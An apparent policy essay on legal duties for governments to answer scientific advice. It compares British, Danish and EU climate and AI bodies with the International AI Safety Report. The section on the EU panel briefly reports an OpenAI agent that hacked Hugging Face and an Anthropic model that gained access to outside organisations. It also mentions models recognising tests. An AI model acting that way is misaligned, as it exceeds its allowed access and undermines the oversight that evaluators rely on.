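The best evidence that endorsement matters comes from court cases in which campaigners use IPCC reports against governments. In 2019 the Supreme Court of the Netherlands ordered the Dutch state to cut emissions by at least 25% from their 1990 level by the end of 2020. That figure goes back to a chapter of the IPCC's 2007 report that governments had accepted as a whole, not to the summary they had approved line by line. The state did not dispute the report's findings. This suggests that acceptance, the lighter form of endorsement, can also bind a government. It might suit AI assessments better, since governments could accept a finished report as balanced without changing its wording.

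In 2026 the United States declined to put its name to the International AI Safety Report, which came out on time with one fewer backer. Under the IPCC's consensus rules, one determined government could have delayed the report or bargained over its contents.

Approval would also make the evidence older. If written comments, revisions and a session took three months, the newest evidence in the 2026 edition would have been five months old at publication instead of two. At METR's latest doubling time, the length of tasks that AI agents can complete grows 2.6-fold in five months, compared with 1.5-fold in two.

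In the American dispute, the government's earlier approval of IPCC summaries does not seem to have restrained anyone. Campaigners won in court because of a domestic law on advisory committees, and the administration still has to produce a national climate assessment because Congress requires one. Britain's Climate Change Committee is also established by law, and ministers must respond to its advice.

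## Laws and rules that make governments answer advice

A duty to respond is a rule that requires a government to answer advice publicly within a set time. For example, an Act of Parliament requires British ministers to answer the Climate Change Committee. No such duty applies to the International AI Safety Report or the UN Scientific Panel's reports, so a government can ignore both without saying so publicly.

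The table compares the rules for climate and AI advice.

| Advice | Who must answer | By when | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate Change Committee, on emission limits | Energy secretary, with reasons for any departure | Before each limit becomes law | Courts can review the decision |
| Climate Change Committee, yearly progress report | UK government | 15 October | Courts could order a reply |
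| Danish Council on Climate Change | Climate minister | Once a year | Parliament can hold the minister to account |
| Alert from the EU's scientific panel on AI | Nobody in public | No date in the AI Act | Nothing |
| Report by a House of Commons committee | UK government | Two months, by convention | Criticism |
| International AI Safety Report and UN Scientific Panel | Nobody | No date | Nothing |

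### The British climate law

The Climate Change Act 2008 requires a cap on British emissions, called a carbon budget, for every five-year period. Ministers must set each budget about twelve years before it starts. The Climate Change Committee, a small group of experts with its own analysts, recommends a level and publishes its reasoning. The energy secretary must take the advice into account and then ask both houses of Parliament to approve a figure. Ministers may choose a different level from the committee's, but must publish their reasons.

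Between 2009 and 2021, Labour, coalition and Conservative governments in the UK set six carbon budgets, all at a level the Climate Change Committee had recommended. They came closest to rejecting its advice over the fourth, in 2011, when the Treasury and the business secretary, Vince Cable, thought the proposed level would hurt industry. The cabinet accepted it only with a promise to review it in 2014. Under the Climate Change Act 2008, ministers can change a budget only if circumstances have changed significantly, and they must get the committee's advice first. The committee found no such change, and the government kept the budget.

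Ministers have been much slower to adopt the policies needed to meet the budgets. The committee reports on progress every summer, and the government must reply by 15 October. In 2019 the committee found that ministers had fully delivered only one of the 25 main policies it had asked for a year earlier, and had made no progress on ten.

A government that accepts a budget is rarely still in office when the budget begins, while new policies on heating or farming cost money and lose votes straight away. The law also requires a minister who rejects a budget to give reasons and win a vote, whereas a minister replying to the yearly report can just promise to consider a recommendation.

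*The influence of climate change advisory bodies on political debates* (Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan, 2021) examines how members of Parliament had used the committee's work in debates since the Act. Members of the main parties treated the committee as a trusted source of information, and used its analysis to question ministers and argue for stronger policies. This is good evidence that the committee changed what members could argue, because opposition members rarely have analysts who can check a ministry's figures. It is weaker evidence that the committee changed anyone's vote, since members may quote an expert to support a view they already held.

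The Climate Change Act also helped bring an international finding into British law. The IPCC published its report on 1.5°C of warming on 8 October 2018, and a week later ministers asked the Committee on Climate Change whether to change the UK's long-term emissions target. On 2 May 2019 the committee recommended net zero emissions by 2050. The new target became law on 27 June, less than nine months after the IPCC's report. Street protests and a departing prime minister's wish for a legacy also helped. Each step left a dated document, and no comparable record exists for a finding from the International AI Safety Report.

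Campaigners can take ministers to court over an inadequate answer. In July 2022 the High Court ruled that the UK government's net zero strategy broke the Climate Change Act 2008, partly because ministers had not told Parliament how much they expected individual policies to contribute. The campaign groups that brought the case won again in May 2024 over the replacement plan. The judges enforced the duties to plan and to report, but did not require ministers to follow the Climate Change Committee's recommendations.

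Parliament can also abolish the duty. In October 2025 Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, promised to repeal the Act.

### Denmark's yearly verdict

Denmark's Climate Act of 2020 sets a target of cutting emissions to 70% below 1990 levels by 2030. Each February the Danish Council on Climate Change, an independent expert body, judges whether the government has shown that it will meet the target. The climate minister must respond to the council's recommendations during the year and account to parliament for progress. If the country is not on course, the minister must propose further measures.

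The council found in 2021, 2022 and 2023 that the government had not shown it would meet the target. In 2024 the government agreed with farmers and environmental groups to tax livestock emissions. A separate group of economists had worked out the options for the tax, so the council deserves only part of the credit.

The Danish law makes it harder for a government to hide a poor response to advice. The British committee makes dozens of recommendations a year, and ministers can point to the ones they have followed. The Danish council makes recommendations too, but it also gives one overall verdict, which a journalist can report in a sentence. Nobody could give such a verdict on frontier AI today, because no government has set a target for how much risk it will accept.

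### The EU's scientific panel and its alerts

The EU's AI Act created a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts, who can formally warn the European Commission's AI Office about a particular AI model by sending a "qualified alert". *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), an explainer on artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes the procedure.

Under the EU AI Act, the scientific panel can issue an alert only if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model meets those conditions if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it. The panel must describe the facts, justify its concern and name a contact at the developer. A simple majority must approve the alert, which means 31 members if all 60 count.

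If the members know too little to decide, a third of them can authorise a request for the developer's documents. The request goes through the AI Office, which can refuse it.

After receiving an alert, the Commission may demand information, evaluate the model and ask the developer to reduce the risk. It may also classify the model as one with systemic risk, which obliges the developer to assess and limit the dangers, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. An alert can eventually lead to a fine for a company. These powers are optional, however, and the Commission faces no penalty for ignoring an alert. The Act sets no deadline for a public reply and does not require the Commission to explain why it has taken no action.

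The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission would rely on alerts from the Act's scientific panel during that year. But applications for the panel stayed open until mid-September, and the Commission did not appoint the members until 1 June 2026, so nobody could issue an alert for the first ten months.

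In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments that would postpone the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring. The AI Office still gained its powers over general-purpose models in August 2026.

No alert seems to have become public since then. The European Commission's page on the panel had no mention of one in early November. Some alerts could contain business secrets, so outsiders might not hear of one immediately.

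The AI Act scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 to discuss incidents in which people lost control of models, how well people can monitor models, and AI that improves itself. It met in person for the first time on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

The AI Office did not need an alert to request information from OpenAI and Anthropic. Five days after the special meeting, the Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed the requests, which concerned the OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model that gained access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews story, reports that the office had judged the documents the companies volunteered to be insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the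 Act covers these cases. Maarten Herbosch, a member of the panel, argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that developers may not have to report future ones.

The panel could also give findings from the international assessments legal force. Bengio, Maksym Andriushchenko and the panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, all contributed to the 2026 International AI Safety Report. But a finding such as "models increasingly recognise tests" is too general to support an alert that a specific model poses a concrete risk. The members would need evidence about that model, and the developer or a testing institute usually holds that evidence.

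Other EU advisers have even less right to a reply. The European Group on Ethics, which advises the Commission, may choose its own subjects, while the Scientific Advice Mechanism mostly answers the Commission's questions. The group's November 2026 advice covers safety and human agency in the next phase of AI. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence* lists five stages in the group's work, ending with "delivery and impact", and none of them is a reply from the Commission.

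### Ten gaps in Britain

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote in *Guardrails for growth* that the AI Security Institute "is not a regulator". Companies cooperate with the institute voluntarily. The committee wrote that they can therefore withhold a new model from the institute until its release or not report an incident, and that nobody has to act if the institute considers a model less safe than its developer does.

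Advice can fail even if the institute does its job well. If its testers find that a model gives dangerous help with biology, and the developer's own tests find that it does not, no British law determines whose assessment counts. The institute can tell the minister, but the minister has no power to stop the release.

Several of the committee's ten gaps affect whether advisers have anything useful to say:

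- Without a legal right to examine models, the institute can advise only on those that companies choose to share.
- Without independent checks of safety claims or evidence before release, ministers have to take much of the developers' word.
- Without mandatory reports of incidents, advisers may learn about a failure from the press.
- Without protection for whistleblowers, a company's staff risk their careers by telling anyone.

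The government also has no power to act on advice by restricting or halting a model, and nobody has defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable. The committee wants ministers to decide what is acceptable and answer to Parliament for the decision. The institute can report that a model has doubled its score on a dangerous skill, but it cannot say that the model has crossed a limit, because nobody has set one.

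The government's position has changed several times. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models (Rough, House of Commons Library briefing), but the government has not introduced them. In September 2026 the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, asked the AI minister about the government's approach. Narayan (2026) replied within a week that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described the government as struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

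On 19 October, ministers tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would tighten security rules for essential services. The amendment would help the government learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent more of them, with detailed regulations to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) interprets a new clause in the bill much more broadly, as giving the government wide discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. If Smith is right, the bill could partly close the gap in access to models, which the committee still listed a month later because the bill had not become law.

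The government has not yet formally answered *Guardrails for growth*. By convention it replies to a committee within two months, so its answer is due by 18 January 2027. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, gave a partial answer in person to the Liaison Committee on 30 November. Byrne (2026) published the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Byrne welcomed Burnham's four guardrails as echoing his committee's report. Burnham suggested that independent experts could work inside the AI companies. He did not say which guardrails would become law, and none of the four covers whistleblowers or compensation for people harmed by AI.

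The hearing may have done more for transparency than any deadline, because a prime minister who has to face questions on a known date needs to have an answer ready. Burnham published the institute's letter on the afternoon of the hearing.

The two-month deadline for written replies is weaker because it is only a convention. The Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), which covers discrimination, privacy and remedies for people harmed by AI, on 14 September, and a reply was due by 14 November. Three days after the deadline, campaigners wrote to Burnham to complain that the government had not responded (Open Rights Group, *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation*, 2026). They could embarrass the government but could not ask a court to enforce the date.

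### A duty to answer the AI reports

A government could promise to publish a response to each edition of the International AI Safety Report within a fixed time. In it, the government would list the main findings and state which ones matter in its country, what it will do about them, and which ministry is responsible.

Requiring officials to address every main finding would help even if the government disagreed with the Report. The Australian industry ministry's summary left out biological weapons and loss of control, which would be harder to do under such a requirement. A digital ministry would have to ask the health and defence ministries for their sections, so people who plan for attacks would see the relevant chapter. Researchers who want to know whether anyone used a finding could examine the government's response instead of guessing from a stray citation.

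The Report makes no recommendations, so a minister can welcome it without accepting or rejecting anything. Britain asked the Climate Change Committee for advice on the IPCC's report on 1.5°C, which the government did not have to answer directly. The committee turned the finding into an emissions target with a deadline, and ministers then had to take a position on that target. A duty to respond would probably work best in the same way, with a testing institute or an academy writing national advice based on the Report and the minister answering that advice.

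The extra step takes time. Nearly nine months passed between the IPCC's report and the net zero law, and at METR's latest doubling time, a capability would grow about fivefold in that period. The evidence in the 2026 International AI Safety Report was about two months old when the report came out. The table shows how much a capability would have grown between the evidence cut-off and the government's reply under three deadlines.

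| Reply due after publication | Age of the evidence | Growth since the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months, as for Commons committees | 4 months | 2.2-fold |
| 3.5 months, as for yearly climate reports | 5.5 months | 2.9-fold |
| 6 months | 8 months | 4.7-fold |

A two-month deadline is therefore much better than six, and the national advisers should have to say what has changed since the cut-off.

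Critics of legal duties to answer advice expect the answers to become routine, and the British experience partly supports them. Ministers replied to the climate committee every year but delivered few of the policies it recommended. Narayan's September letter was prompt and polite but gave Byrne little new information. Still, the committee and Parliament could judge ministers against their replies, and campaigners have used the Act's reporting duties to win in court. Even a routine answer is an improvement for a finding that has had no official answer anywhere. A government could make routine answers less likely by answering five findings properly instead of fifty briefly.

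Small states have a more serious complaint that replying would leave them less time for the problem itself. Kenya, for example, has no testing institute and few officials who could judge the findings, and those officials could spend weeks on a reply for foreign readers. International deadlines also have little effect, even on richer governments. About 95% of countries missed the February 2025 deadline for new climate pledges under the Paris Agreement. Countries without an institute could reply jointly through a regional body, or say only what help they need to judge the findings. The second kind of reply might be more useful, since before the Geneva meeting governments ranked building their own capacity first.

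Duties to reply might also slow urgent action, because the officials who draft formal replies are often the ones who would handle an emergency. In April 2026 Kendall and Jarvis wrote to businesses two days after the institute published its Mythos tests. If every ministry had first needed to agree on a formal response, the letter would have gone out weeks later. But a duty can set a deadline for an explanation and still let ministers act earlier. The net zero target became law eight weeks after the committee's advice, well within any deadline proposed here. Replies would take staff time, but a country that already runs an institute should be able to manage a short reply to one report a year.

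A duty to answer the assessments could also damage them, because it would give governments a reason to press for softer findings, as a treaty negotiation would. Some governments might withdraw their support to avoid the duty. The United States withdrew its support in 2026, when support required almost nothing of it. The duty should therefore come from each country's own law and apply whether or not the government has endorsed the Report.

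Britain could pass such a law most easily because it has the institute, helps run the Report's secretariat, and has a Parliament that already knows how such laws work. A short clause could require the institute to publish advice on each new edition and ministers to answer it within two months. If ministers missed the deadline, a campaign group could go to court.
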